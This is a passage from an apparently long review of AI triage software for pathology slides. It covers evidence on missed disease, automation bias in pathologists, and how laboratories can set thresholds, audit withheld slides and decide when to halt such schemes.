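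A low-grade adenoma also has different consequences for the patient than normal tissue does. Zuraw notes that it usually means another colonoscopy in a few years, and two of the 15 patients harmed in the IGUANA review had a missed adenoma of this kind. If no pathologist opens the slide, someone has to write the report from the software's result, so POLARIS would have to distinguish adenomas from normal tissue reliably. The 83.04% figure doesn't measure this ability because it combines the two into one group.

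POLARIS seems reasonably consistent between scanners. Julbo and colleagues scanned the Cheltenham slides on two machines, and POLARIS gave the same class on both in 97.93% of cases. According to Zuraw, the developers achieved this by training the software on matched tiles from the two scanners and penalising it when the scores differed. The result is encouraging for laboratories that own one of those two scanners, but it is weaker evidence of how consistent POLARIS would be on a third.

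POLARIS was also a study of old slides, from 2008 to 2019, and every patient had a pathologist's diagnosis.

### When the software and the report disagree

All of these counts depend on the original diagnoses, which are sometimes wrong. Bilal and colleagues had three pathologists look again at CAIMAN's 22 misses. The pathologists judged that 3 of the 6 slides reported as neoplastic were normal, as were 13 of the 16 others. If they were right, CAIMAN missed only 6 abnormal slides, and its sensitivity was 99.7% instead of 99%.

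Three pathologists reviewed cases in which POLARIS differed most from the recorded diagnosis, without knowing the software's result. They agreed with that result in 37 of the 40 cases that Zuraw describes (92.5%). One slide recorded as normal contained the high-grade disease that POLARIS had flagged. In one of the three cases where the panel disagreed with the software, the panel saw high-grade dysplasia. POLARIS had marked the area bright red, but the slide's combined score fell just below the threshold. When the pathologists reviewed the slide again months later, two leaned towards low grade and one towards high grade.

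These reviews are good evidence that routine diagnoses contain errors, but a poor way to correct a sensitivity figure. When reviewers re-read only the disagreements, they either keep the original diagnosis or change it to match the software's, so the software's measured accuracy can only improve. Nobody re-reads the slides that both the software and the original pathologist called normal, so disease that both missed is not counted. CAIMAN cleared about 1,540 slides that the pathologist had also reported as normal. If 1% of those contained something the pathologist had missed, that would add about 15 misses to the remaining 6. A pathology study could easily check for them by re-reading a random sample of such slides, as the ThinPrep approval study did.

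It also matters who re-reads the slides. The CAIMAN reviewers were also study authors. One of them, David Snead, is a director and shareholder of Histofy, the company licensing the software. Simon Graham, who led the IGUANA study, co-founded Histofy. Both worked on the review of IGUANA's errors.

That review had a very different result on slides from the same hospital. After removing a few wrongly coded slides at the start, its pathologists considered only 10 of the 218 missed slides normal or insignificantly abnormal, whereas the CAIMAN reviewers reclassified 16 of 22. The thresholds probably account for much of this difference. At a strict threshold, the few slides still missed are those that look most normal, and a good share of them are likely to be labelling errors, while at a looser threshold most misses are real. The pathologists in the IGUANA review also knew the original diagnosis,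 which may have made them more inclined to agree with it. So a laboratory that relaxes its threshold should not assume that three quarters of its misses will be labelling errors.

The line between harmless and important polyps is also uncertain. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of newer methods, describes a model tested on 238 slides from 24 institutions. The model did about as well as local pathologists, but it often confused hyperplastic polyps with sessile serrated lesions, which can become cancer. Evans and colleagues counted a missed hyperplastic polyp as having no effect on the patient, which is correct only if the polyp really is hyperplastic.

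### Software in routine use

The systems already used in pathology departments mostly leave the reading to pathologists. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes triage as closer to practical use than autonomous diagnosis because it keeps pathologists in charge. They do stay in charge when triage only reorders the worklist. But when the software withholds a slide, triage differs little from autonomous diagnosis, because the software's "normal" is the only reading the slide gets.

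*Improving quality control in the routine practice for histopathological interpretation* (2022) describes the safest arrangement, in which software checks biopsies of the digestive tract after pathologists have reported them. The next day, the laboratory reviews any case where the two disagree. In one rectal biopsy, the pathologist had missed a cancerous piece of tissue outside the microscope's field of view, and the laboratory corrected the report. It also corrected a missed low-grade adenoma of the colon. In a stomach biopsy reported as chronic gastritis, the software indicated dysplasia, and the pathologist withdrew the diagnosis pending further work.

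Like PAPNET in cytology, this arrangement can only add detections. A laboratory could also use it to measure, at no risk to patients, how much disease would be missed if the software withheld slides. Every new case gets both a pathologist's diagnosis and a software result, so the laboratory would only have to count the diseased slides that the software classified as normal.

Geneva University Hospitals use software for a narrower task, detecting *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that pathologists look for on slides with a special stain. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* reports that the detection tool went into use as a beta version in April 2024 and has been fully validated since March 2025, handling about 6,000 slides in the first phase and 1,700 in the second. Pathologists review the results in their ordinary viewing software,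 so here too someone looks at the slides. Because the stain picks out the bacteria, the search is much simpler than looking for every possible disease in a bowel biopsy, and a laboratory might reasonably try withholding slides on a task like this first.

Prostate and breast biopsies have attracted more commercial interest, but the best-known studies do not fill the gap. The 2021 validations of Paige Prostate, an early commercial product for finding prostate cancer, compared the software with diagnoses pathologists had made from the slides. DEBORAH, a more recent trial of Ibex's breast software, covered 9,143 biopsies, and a participating pathologist described its results in April 2026. A pathologist saw the slides in that trial too, so it did not test withholding. Its data could still show how many cancers were in biopsies the software scored as benign, if the investigators report the software's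 result separately from the final diagnosis.

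## Judging whether the cytology and mammography findings apply to pathologists

The bowel studies counted the disease on slides that software would withhold, but they did not test how well pathologists would read the slides it flagged. To estimate that, laboratories have mostly had to borrow figures from cytology screeners and radiologists. A few experiments have now tested pathologists directly. The pathologists saw every slide, so the results cover reader misses and automation bias, but not the effect of withholding slides.

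### Experiments with pathologists

Five studies had the same pathologists judge the same material with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) had pathologists identify which of two liver cancers each slide showed. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) had participants estimate the percentage of tumour cells in small image patches. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) used throat biopsies that ranged from normal lining to invasive cancer.

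The other two studies used lung specimens. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, set four tasks, including working out where a tumour had started. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) reports a smaller test of a program called LitePath, in which pathologists distinguished primary lung cancers from tumours that had spread to the lung.

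| Study | Readers | Material | Correct unaided judgements lost with AI | Kind of AI error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kiani and colleagues** | 11 | 80 liver cancer slides | Reported only as odds | Wrong type of cancer |
| **Rosbach and colleagues** | 28 | 20 image patches | 38 in 560 AI-aided estimates | Estimate too high or too low |
| **Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues** | 8 | 115 throat biopsies | 5, on the 6 carcinomas the AI missed | Carcinoma classed as something milder |
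| **Guo and colleagues** | 8 | 658 lung cases | 12 of the 34 exposed to a wrong AI answer | Mostly wrong tumour type or origin |
| **LitePath** | 4 | 120 lung cases | 21 of 410, whether or not the AI was wrong | Wrong tumour origin |

Average accuracy can hide this kind of harm. *iSight* (2026), for example, reports that eight pathologists grading 200 images of stained tissue became more accurate after seeing AI advice. In the liver study, average accuracy was 89.8% without the software and 91.4% with it, a difference that chance could explain. When the software was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 4.3 times as high with it as without it. When it was wrong, the odds were about a quarter of what they were without it (odds ratio 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.51). A pathologist who would get 80% of those slides right without the software would get about 50% right with it.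 Kiani and colleagues found both effects at every level of experience.

Rosbach and colleagues report that participants abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice from the software in 38 of 560 estimates (7%). They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum that some genetic tests need. But the 560 include many estimates where this bias could not occur, because the software was right or the participant had already been wrong alone. If, for example, the software had been wrong in 140 estimates and participants had been right alone in 100 of those, the rate among those 100 would be 38%.

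Participants moved from wrong to right after correct advice only 29 times, so by this measure the software did more harm than good. Their estimates did move closer to the truth on average. Everyone worked without AI first and nobody repeated the task without AI, so ordinary inconsistency probably explains some of the 38 reversals.

Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the estimates in those cases missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the participant's own first estimate and the software's. Without the countdown, the participant's estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the software's had a weight of 0.41. With it, the weights were 0.50 and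 0.48. A laboratory that uses triage to raise each pathologist's daily quota might therefore increase reliance on the software, although a countdown is a crude imitation of a heavy workload.

Guo and colleagues had much better software, which was right 97.7% of the time and raised pathologists' accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. In the 120 readings where it was wrong, pathologists gave the same wrong answer 93 times. That count is a poor measure of blind trust, because in 86 of the 120 readings the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. A fairer measure is that pathologists lost 12 of the 34 judgements they had got right alone, or 35%. This figure is very uncertain because the 120 readings come from only 15 cases. Only two of those cases involved telling benign from malignant tissue, the task most like pre-screening. Pathologists had been right alone in three of the 16 readings of those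 two cases, and they kept all three answers.

The throat biopsies provide the best test of missed disease. The software classed 6 of 39 carcinomas as something milder. Eight pathologists read those six with the software's wrong answer on the screen, and they missed the carcinoma in 19 of the 48 readings. In 14 of those 19, the same pathologist had also missed it without the software, so the software's error caused the other five misses.

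The pathologists found 29 of the 48 with the software. Even if they had also found all 29 alone, their unaided total would have been 34, or 71%, compared with 60% with the software. The bias therefore lowered detection by at most about ten percentage points, a third of the fall that Taib and colleagues measured in mammography. Because there were only six carcinomas, the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller. The software's help on other slides more than made up for this loss, and overall sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 82.7% to 88.8%.

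False alarms seem to have done less harm. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that pathologists corrected all three cases in which the software mistook high-grade dysplasia for carcinoma. However, the software's published predictive value implies six false carcinoma diagnoses, so it is unclear what happened to the other three.

Experience seems to help pathologists more than it helped mammogram readers. With LitePath, the two junior pathologists lost 17 of 186 correct answers (9%) and the two senior ones lost 4 of 224 (2%). The juniors also corrected far more errors, 52 compared with 15 for the seniors. In the throat study, the software displayed a low confidence rating for all six missed carcinomas, but less experienced pathologists still followed the software.

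### Disease missed on flagged slides

Like cytology screeners and radiologists, pathologists can overlook disease on a flagged slide, or see it and dismiss it. In the throat study, pathologists working without AI missed 17% of the carcinomas. Pathologists' unaided accuracy was 76.8% on 99 frozen sections (tissue frozen and read during an operation), but Guo and colleagues had chosen sections that pathologists found uncertain.

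Rates in routine work are probably lower. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) followed pathologists at three English hospitals who used Paige Prostate. In one phase, the pathologists recorded a diagnosis for 386 cases before they opened the AI result, and then changed 21 reports (5.4%). Nineteen of the changes affected only the grade of a cancer they had already found. Of the other two cases, one went from benign to low-grade cancer and one from benign to ASAP (atypical small acinar proliferation, a cluster of suspicious glands too small to call cancer). This count excludes anything that both the pathologist and the software missed.

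Pathologists who miss a cancer in tissue are also more likely than mammogram readers to report a lesser abnormality. In 15 readings from the throat study, pathologists did not diagnose carcinoma despite correct AI output, but each time they reported high-grade dysplasia, which also calls for prompt attention. When a mammogram reader misses a cancer, the woman usually waits two years for her next screening. A laboratory can therefore assume that its pathologists miss some flagged disease, but it should measure its own miss rate rather than use one from screening. It should count under-graded disease separately from disease called benign.

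### Silence from the software

A missing mark can lead a reader to shorten the search or dismiss a doubtful finding, as in the mammography experiments. The same could happen in slide pre-screening when the software flags a slide but highlights an area that doesn't contain the tumour.

Unmarked slides from a flagged patient carry the same risk. The prostate cases in Browning and colleagues' study averaged about nine slides. If the software flags one slide and the pathologist reads all nine, the pathologist has good reason to expect the eight unflagged slides to be normal. Reading them is still far better than archiving them unread. If the upper-limit figures from the throat study applied, a pathologist would find disease on 60% of the diseased unflagged slides instead of 71%, but would find none if the laboratory archived them.

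The throat biopsies are the main direct evidence that this bias affects pathologists, but they are an imperfect match because the software displayed a wrong diagnosis, whereas a triage system may display nothing. Radiologists reading prostate scans have shown the same behaviour with less prompting. *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI* describes a reader who noticed a subtle lesion, which a biopsy showed to be cancer, but lowered the suspicion score after seeing that the AI had not detected it.

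A pathologist may also become less careful just because software is involved. In the prostate case where the diagnosis changed from benign to cancer, the pathologist had seen the tiny focus, leaned towards benign and considered ordering a stain to check. The pathologist later said that knowing an AI reading would follow had changed how they handled the focus. The AI marked it as suspicious, so no harm resulted. In pre-screening the software runs first, so a pathologist who trusts it to pick up tiny foci would have no later check.

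Some evidence points the other way. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a colleague. People may be more suspicious of new software than of a person they know.

That suspicion may fade. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists using software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. This may be partly because they got better at judging when to trust the software. Even so, a two-session experiment probably underestimates how much pathologists would defer to a system they had used for years.

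### Disease among the low-ranked slides

Low-scoring mammograms include very few cancers because the software ranks examinations well and cancer is rare to begin with. Pathology software can also rank slides well, but disease is common in many biopsy streams. At the three prostate centres, 55% to 76% of cases were malignant in the year before the study.

The table shows what would happen to 10,000 cases in a screening programme and in a prostate service if a system withheld 1% of diseased cases and cleared 60% of normal ones.

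| | 0.5% diseased | 70% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases cleared** | 5,970 | 1,870 |
| **Diseased cases among them** | 0.5 | 70 |
| **Rate** | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 27 |

The same software would withhold 140 times as much disease in the prostate service and save less than a third as much work.

The prostate study shows how unreliable a negative result can look in such a service. In the phase where pathologists recorded their diagnosis before seeing the AI's result, 17% to 23% of the cases that Paige Prostate classed as negative had a final diagnosis of cancer or ASAP, depending on the hospital. Of the 11 patients, nine had ASAP and two had cancer. In a later phase, the proportion was 0% to 13%, and all six missed cases were ASAP. But pathologists had written the reference reports for that phase with the AI's help, which would tend to favour the software. Browning and colleagues tested Paige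 Prostate as an assistant, and a system built for triage would use a more cautious threshold.

Pathologists might catch much of the cancer that such software misses. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* describes 22 slides that an algorithm classed as negative although a special stain had confirmed cancer. A pathologist re-read these slides using only the ordinary stain, mixed with 12 others. They called one of the 22 benign, judged 16 doubtful enough to need the special stain, and diagnosed cancer without it on at least four, three of them high-grade.

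Withholding those slides would therefore have meant missing disease that a pathologist would have pursued. In mammography, by contrast, readers found only about 37% of the cancers that Lunit's software failed to locate. This comparison somewhat overstates the pathologist's performance, because the 12 added slides also contained cancer, and anyone reading a run of suspicious slides becomes more likely to suspect the next one.

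### A richer case mix

The prevalence effect should make pathologists more willing to report disease on a flagged list. A system that flags 99% of diseased cases and 40% of normal ones multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.5, whatever the starting prevalence. Prevalence would rise from 0.5% to 1.2% in screening and from 70% to 85% in the prostate service. If readers adjust to the odds, as in the rough calculation for mammography, their threshold for reporting disease would shift by the same small amount in both settings, even though disease is already common in pathology. A reader who started at 70% sensitivity would reach about 73%.

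Pathologists also have clinical information, which may weaken the effect. A request form might mention a raised blood test result or a suspicious scan, which is better evidence about that patient than the average for the list. In the experiments where cytologists and laboratory staff shifted their thresholds, they judged isolated images of cells without any patient history.

Most AI reader studies in pathology cannot detect whether the mix of cases affects what pathologists miss, because they keep that mix fixed. LitePath's readers saw 60 primary and 60 secondary tumours both with and without AI. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) describes a larger study that also balanced the diagnoses, with 3,824 readings by eight pathologists. To measure the effect, researchers would have to place the same slides in a full worklist and in one containing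 only flagged cases.

A lower threshold also has different consequences in pathology. A woman recalled after a mammogram has more tests, and a biopsy usually settles whether she has cancer. Once a patient has had a biopsy, the pathologist's reading of it is often the final test. Stains and second opinions catch some false alarms, but any they don't catch can lead to surgery.

### Diagnoses and slides the software has not seen

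Screening software detects one disease, or a short list of related changes. A pathologist who opens a biopsy may find an infection, an immune disease, a lymphoma or a tumour that has spread from elsewhere. *Implementation of deep learning in liver pathology optimizes diagnosis of benign lesions* reports that an algorithm trained on two kinds of malignant tumour cannot recognise any other kind. Kiani and colleagues' assistant would have divided its probability between two liver cancers even if someone had uploaded an image of a third.

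The danger depends on what the developers trained the software to recognise. Software trained to recognise prostate cancer may give a low score to a lymphoma in the prostate because the two don't look alike. Software trained to recognise normal tissue is more likely to flag the lymphoma as abnormal, but it can still miss cancers, as IGUANA did with a signet ring cancer in the bowel.

Ordinary validation rarely shows that software misses a rare disease. If a disease appears on one slide in 5,000, a test set of 5,000 slides has a 37% chance of containing no example. Even one or two examples would be too few to estimate how often the software misses that disease. Mammography studies with a million examinations can't provide that estimate, because they test detection of breast cancer on mammograms.

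Slides also vary between laboratories, which cut and stain tissue differently and use different scanners. When Guo and colleagues tested their software at several hospitals, its area under the curve for telling benign from malignant biopsies fell from 0.970 at the original hospital to 0.916 at another. It fell by 0.09 and 0.12 at two hospitals for separating primary from secondary tumours in surgical specimens, but rose by 0.14 for one subtyping task. These comparisons mix differences in patients with differences in slides and scanners, but they show that a laboratory can't predict its own result from another's. Mammography software has the same problem, as Google's recalibration at British sites showed.

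Preparation faults add to the difficulty. In the throat carcinomas that the software missed, the tissue was crushed, the section was cut at an awkward angle, or the cancer was hidden under a normal surface. A pathologist who notices such a fault can ask for another section, but only if the software doesn't withhold the slide.

AI may also weaken this safeguard on slides that pathologists do read. At all three prostate centres, pathologists ordered special stains for fewer cases once they used the software, and the odds of a case getting them fell to between a third and a half of what they had been. Much of that reduction is probably a real saving. But when a pathologist skips a stain because the software gave a falsely reassuring result, that stain might have corrected the diagnosis.

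### No later screening round

Screening programmes examine people repeatedly, so they do not depend on a single reading. If software withholds a mammogram showing a small cancer, the next examination, about two years later, gives the programme another chance to find it. The delay may still harm the woman, particularly if the tumour grows fast.

Clinicians usually order a biopsy to answer a question they already have. A benign report may end the investigation, and the patient may have no reason to return until symptoms get worse. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues note that longer diagnostic delays in throat cancer are associated with poorer survival. The prostate patient whose diagnosis changed from benign to ASAP had less to lose from a missed diagnosis. His doctors planned to repeat the biopsy more readily if his blood test result rose, and they would have had less reason to do so if the benign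 report had not been corrected.

Pathology has partial substitutes for a second round of screening. A clinician may distrust a benign report that doesn't fit a suspicious scan, and someone can re-examine the archived slide. Patients in bowel screening may have another test later. These checks work best when the clinician strongly suspected disease, and they protect patients least when the biopsy was the only evidence of it, as in microscopic colitis.

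The lack of a next screening round also makes errors harder to count. Breast programmes can count interval cancers, but when a pathology patient returns with advanced disease, perhaps nobody will connect it to a slide that software cleared two years earlier. A low number of reported misses would therefore be weak evidence that the triage system is safe.

### How much carries over

The best argument for applying these findings to pathologists is that the mechanisms behind them depend on people and workflows rather than on the type of image. Wrong automated advice has misled students flying a simulated aircraft, medical students writing prescriptions, radiologists and now pathologists. Cytology is a closer comparison than mammography because its readers search stained cells on glass slides. MAVARIC suggests that these readers find less disease with automation than when they read by hand. Pathologists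 who review only flagged cases will also miss disease in any case the system wrongly leaves unflagged, regardless of how automated advice affects their judgment.

However, nearly every number that a pathology laboratory would want to use from these fields depends on conditions that differ in pathology. A prostate service may have more than 100 times the disease prevalence of a breast screening programme, nine slides per patient, a clinical history and the option of further stains. There is also little evidence on whether pathologists miss what the software misses. The only omissions in these experiments that can be traced from the software to the reader involve six throat carcinomas. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a review, notes that few pathology studies have examined users' behaviour prospectively, and *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*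 calls automation bias in pathology "important but incompletely characterised".

The second argument rules out copying a miss rate or a threshold from screening. The warnings still apply, because pathologists have already shown the behaviour they describe. The reassuring finding that cleared cases contain almost no disease transfers worst, because it depends on disease being rare. A laboratory would therefore be wrong to accept mammography's evidence on cleared cases while dismissing its evidence on automation bias as a problem for radiologists.

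| Finding from screening | Likely transfer to slide pre-screening | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Readers miss disease they are shown** | Strong, but the rate will differ and many misses will be under-grading | Pathologists' sensitivity on flagged slides in routine work |
| **Silence from the software lowers detection** | Probable on unmarked areas and on unflagged slides from a flagged patient; irrelevant to withheld slides | A larger test with real omissions and a repeated unaided reading |
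| **Low-ranked cases contain little disease** | Weak where disease is common; better in screening-like streams | Full reading of cleared slides, by organ and reason for biopsy |
| **A richer case mix lowers the threshold for calling disease** | Probable but small; clinical notes may weaken it | The same pathologists reading the same slides in full and flagged worklists |
| **Accuracy on the target disease describes what the software misses** | Poor, because biopsies contain many other diagnoses | Tests on collections of rare diseases and poorly prepared slides |
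| **A later round catches some of the misses** | Poor for most diagnostic biopsies | Follow-up of patients whose slides the software would have cleared |

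## Setting the threshold, auditing unread slides and deciding when to stop

A laboratory can't use a miss rate or a threshold from screening, so it has to measure its own. It should do most of this while pathologists still read every slide, because missed disease is much harder to count once nobody reads the unflagged slides.

### Choosing what to limit

Before setting a threshold, the laboratory should state the largest share of disease it is willing to withhold from its pathologists. It may be tempted to use negative predictive value instead, because it can measure that directly by auditing withheld slides.

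If auditors read 300 randomly chosen withheld slides and find no disease, the disease rate among all withheld slides could still plausibly be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 300 clean slides would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. In general, n clean slides give an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The amount of disease that 1% represents depends on how common disease is. The table compares two laboratories that each receive 1,000 single-slide cases and withhold half of them.

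| | 1.5% diseased | 40% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| **Diseased cases received** | 15 | 400 |
| **Diseased cases withheld, at 1% of 500** | 5 | 5 |
| **Negative predictive value** | 99% | 99% |
| **Share of disease missed** | 33% | 1.25% |

Both laboratories could report the same clean audit, even though the first might be missing a third of its disease. The limit therefore has to apply to the share of disease missed.

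Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) give nearly the opposite advice in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies. They consider predictive values more relevant than sensitivity for local testing. This is reasonable when a radiologist checks the software's output, because predictive values show how far to trust each result. But it is the wrong priority for withheld cases, where a high negative predictive value may only mean that disease is rare.

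A laboratory usually needs more than one limit, because it might accept the software withholding 3% of mild inflammation cases but only 0.5% of cancers. It would then have to count each group separately. By the same 3/n rule, it would need about 600 cancers with no misses to show that the software withholds no more than 0.5% of them.

### Setting the threshold on local slides

The laboratory can then run the software on archived slides that its own pathologists have read in full. It should use consecutive cases, since a collection of clear examples would make the software look more accurate than it is. If a flag on one slide will lead the pathologist to open the patient's whole set, each patient's score should be the highest score among their slides.

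The simplest cautious choice is to set the threshold just below the lowest score of any diseased patient in the archive. The software then flags every diseased patient in the archive, but a future diseased patient could still score lower. The 3/n rule applies here too, with n as the number of diseased patients in the archive. With 300, up to 1% of future diseased patients might score below the threshold, and with 100, up to 3% might.

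A larger archive lets the laboratory clear more normal slides. With 1,000 diseased patients, it could leave the four with the lowest scores below the threshold and still keep the upper limit on the miss rate at about 0.9%. Those four are often unusual or mislabelled cases with very low scores, so accepting those misses may allow a considerably higher threshold.

Brady and colleagues regard local testing as essential even after a regulator has cleared the software, and a department can do it on archived slides without connecting the software to its daily workflow. The result holds only if future slides resemble the archived ones, and the test can't show whether the software would miss diseases that the archive doesn't contain. The laboratory should therefore also list the material that always goes to a pathologist, including slides the software can't process and biopsies for conditions it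 handles badly, such as microscopic colitis for IGUANA.

### Running the software silently

In silent running, the software scores each new case, but pathologists read every case without seeing the scores. The laboratory then counts the diseased cases that scored below the threshold. This tests the threshold on current patients, stains and scanners without adding risk for patients. If staff adjust the threshold after seeing the results, they need to test it again on new cases.

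If 40% of cases are diseased, it takes about 750 cases to collect 300 diseased ones, and a busy department might receive that many within weeks. If 1.5% are diseased, it takes 20,000 cases.

The count includes only disease that the pathologists found. To estimate how much disease both they and the software missed, a second pathologist has to re-read a random sample of the slides that both classified as normal. The laboratory also has to decide in advance what to do when the software gives a very high score to a slide reported as normal. Someone should look at that slide again for the patient's sake, but the original report has to stay on record for the comparison.

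### Reducing the reading before ending it

If two pathologists normally read each case, the next stage is to have only one read the low-scoring cases, as MASAI did for most mammograms. That pathologist doesn't need to know which cases scored low. Any disease they find in those cases would have been missed if nobody had read them, so the laboratory can count these misses before any patient is harmed by them.

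A laboratory with only one reader per case has no second reader to remove. It could begin with one type of biopsy and a very cautious threshold, then relax the threshold in stages, as the Danish mammography programme did. It could also have a pathologist look quickly at the unflagged slides at low magnification, although the prevalence effect would probably make the pathologist miss more of the disease among them.

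DEBORAH, the trial of Ibex's breast biopsy software, introduced the software in two stages, according to Bailey (2026), a pathologist at one of the five participating centres. For the first three months, a pathologist wrote a report and then compared it with the software's result, and a second person read the case only if the two differed. For the next nine months, the software analysed the slides first and ordered extra stains, but a pathologist still reviewed the whole slide.

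Bailey reports 100% sensitivity and 99.6% specificity for telling malignant from benign biopsies. Together with the reported predictive values, these figures imply that about 40% of the biopsies were malignant. If the figures cover all 9,143 biopsies in the trial, the software classified some 3,600 malignant ones with almost no misses, which would put the upper limit on its miss rate at around 0.1% or slightly higher. However, pathologists settled the diagnoses after seeing the software's output, which would tend to favour the software. The result is a good reason to try silent running with this software, but it can't replace the silent run.

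### Auditing withheld slides

Brady and colleagues describe a common way of monitoring software, which compares its output with the radiologist's report. This method doesn't work for slides the laboratory withholds from review, because they have no such report. For software that works without a reader, Brady and colleagues suggest periodically checking a random sample of cases against the ground truth.

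To know how large the sample must be, the laboratory has to convert its limit on missed disease into a rate among withheld cases:

largest acceptable rate = share of all cases with disease × largest acceptable share of disease missed ÷ share of cases withheld

If each laboratory in the earlier table allows 1% of disease to be missed, the figures are:

| | 1.5% diseased | 40% diseased |
|---|---|---|
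| **Largest acceptable rate among withheld cases** | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| **Clean audited cases needed** | 10,000 | 375 |
| **Cases received by then, auditing every withheld case** | 20,000 | 750 |
| **Cases received by then, auditing one withheld case in ten** | 200,000 | 7,500 |

The third row matches the number of cases needed for silent running, because auditing every withheld case means reading every case. Auditing one in ten takes ten times as long to give the same certainty, and patients are exposed to any misses in the meantime. This is the main reason to measure misses before withholding begins. A laboratory with 1.5% prevalence may never be able to confirm a 1% limit by sampling. Confirming a 10% limit would take 1,000 clean slides, but few laboratories would want to miss a tenth of their disease.

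Finding one diseased case raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Two cases raise it to 6.3/n and three to 7.8/n. A single case doesn't mean that the software has failed. If the laboratory with 40% prevalence found one diseased case among 375, the software could be missing up to 1.6% of all disease.

The US rules for cervical cytology are a useful model for choosing the sample. A laboratory must rescreen 10% of negative cases, including some chosen at random and some from women at higher risk, and screeners shouldn't know in advance which slides will be chosen. The laboratory must finish the second reading before it reports those results, so a woman whose slide is in the sample benefits from the check. A laboratory that uses this method for withheld slides should count the random and higher-risk cases separately, because disease is more common in the higher-risk group. Reading 10%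 of the slides will correct only about a tenth of the misses.

### Keeping auditors blind and testing them

Auditors should not know that the software cleared a slide. If they do, automation bias and the prevalence effect will make them more likely to call it normal, and every lesion they overlook will make the software look safer. Mixing audited slides into the ordinary worklist solves part of this problem. But if flagged slides normally carry coloured marks, the pathologist can tell that an unmarked slide was cleared. The laboratory would have to hide the marks on some flagged slides, or on all slides until the pathologist has recorded a diagnosis.

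Even blinded auditors miss some disease. If they recognise only 80% of it, 300 clean slides are consistent with a true rate as high as 1.25%, rather than 1%. To measure how much the auditors miss, a staff member who isn't one of them can add slides with known disease under new identifiers and later check how many they found. If they found 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%, so the laboratory has to accumulate results over many months.

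Planted slides should show the kind of disease that the software is likely to leave unflagged, such as a tiny focus of cancer or a faint patch of inflammation. Auditors who recognise a large, obvious tumour may still miss these. The slides should also be rare enough not to noticeably raise the prevalence of disease in the worklist. Whoever plants them has to make sure that no report on an invented patient leaves the laboratory.

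The laboratory can test the software with the same slides by running them through the whole system, from the scanner onwards. This can reveal faults outside the algorithm, such as a setting that sends flagged slides to the wrong list.

### Deciding when to stop

Before the scheme begins, the laboratory should write down what will halt it, because staff can nearly always find a reason to attribute a bad month to bad luck, sometimes correctly.

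Suppose the laboratory with 40% prevalence audits 100 withheld slides a month and halts if it finds three or more with disease. If the software misses the permitted 1% of disease, the chance of a needless halt is about 5% in any month and 44% over a year. If it misses 3%, the chance of a halt is 43% in the first month and 82% within three months. Requiring four diseased slides would reduce needless halts but delay the necessary ones, and only a larger sample would improve both.

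In the laboratory with 1.5% prevalence, the same audit would find about one diseased slide a year even if the software missed 3% of disease. An audit of that size would reveal a problem too slowly, so the laboratory needs faster warning signs.

The quickest measure is the share of cases that the software clears. If it normally clears half of 1,000 cases a week, chance alone will move the figure by about three percentage points either way. A jump to 55% should lead to an investigation that week. The patients, the slides or the software have probably changed, though the jump doesn't prove that the software has missed any disease. Brady and colleagues also recommend tracking cases that the software fails to process. In a triage scheme, those cases should go to a pathologist automatically.

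Vara (2026) describes ATMON, a commercial monitoring system for mammography that sets the threshold for each screening site and tracks changes in equipment and daily performance. If the measurements move outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read every examination. The measurements include cancer detection and recall rates, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

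A falling cancer detection rate can reveal a serious breakdown in AI triage, but not a small, steady loss of cancers in cases the software withholds from review. A site that screens 10,000 women and normally finds six cancers per 1,000 expects to find 60, give or take about 15 by chance. It would not notice if the software cleared one or two women who had cancer.

A single serious miss, such as a high-grade cancer on a withheld slide, deserves investigation even if the total number of misses is within the limit. The laboratory can then search for other withheld slides with similar features and have someone read them.

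Brady and colleagues call for a simple way for staff to switch off autonomous software and a plan that covers whom to notify and how the department will work during the investigation. In pathology, that plan depends on staffing. A laboratory that has given up the pathologists who used to read the withheld slides can't return to full reading when the rule requires it. Laboratories also need to keep a list of every withheld slide, because after a halt someone has to re-read those cleared since the last satisfactory check.

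### Repeating the checks after a change

A threshold is tied to the scores that one version of the software gives to one laboratory's images. A new scanner may change colour or sharpness, a new batch of stain may make nuclei darker, and a software update may change how the scores are calculated. Any of these can move the scores of diseased slides below an unchanged threshold.

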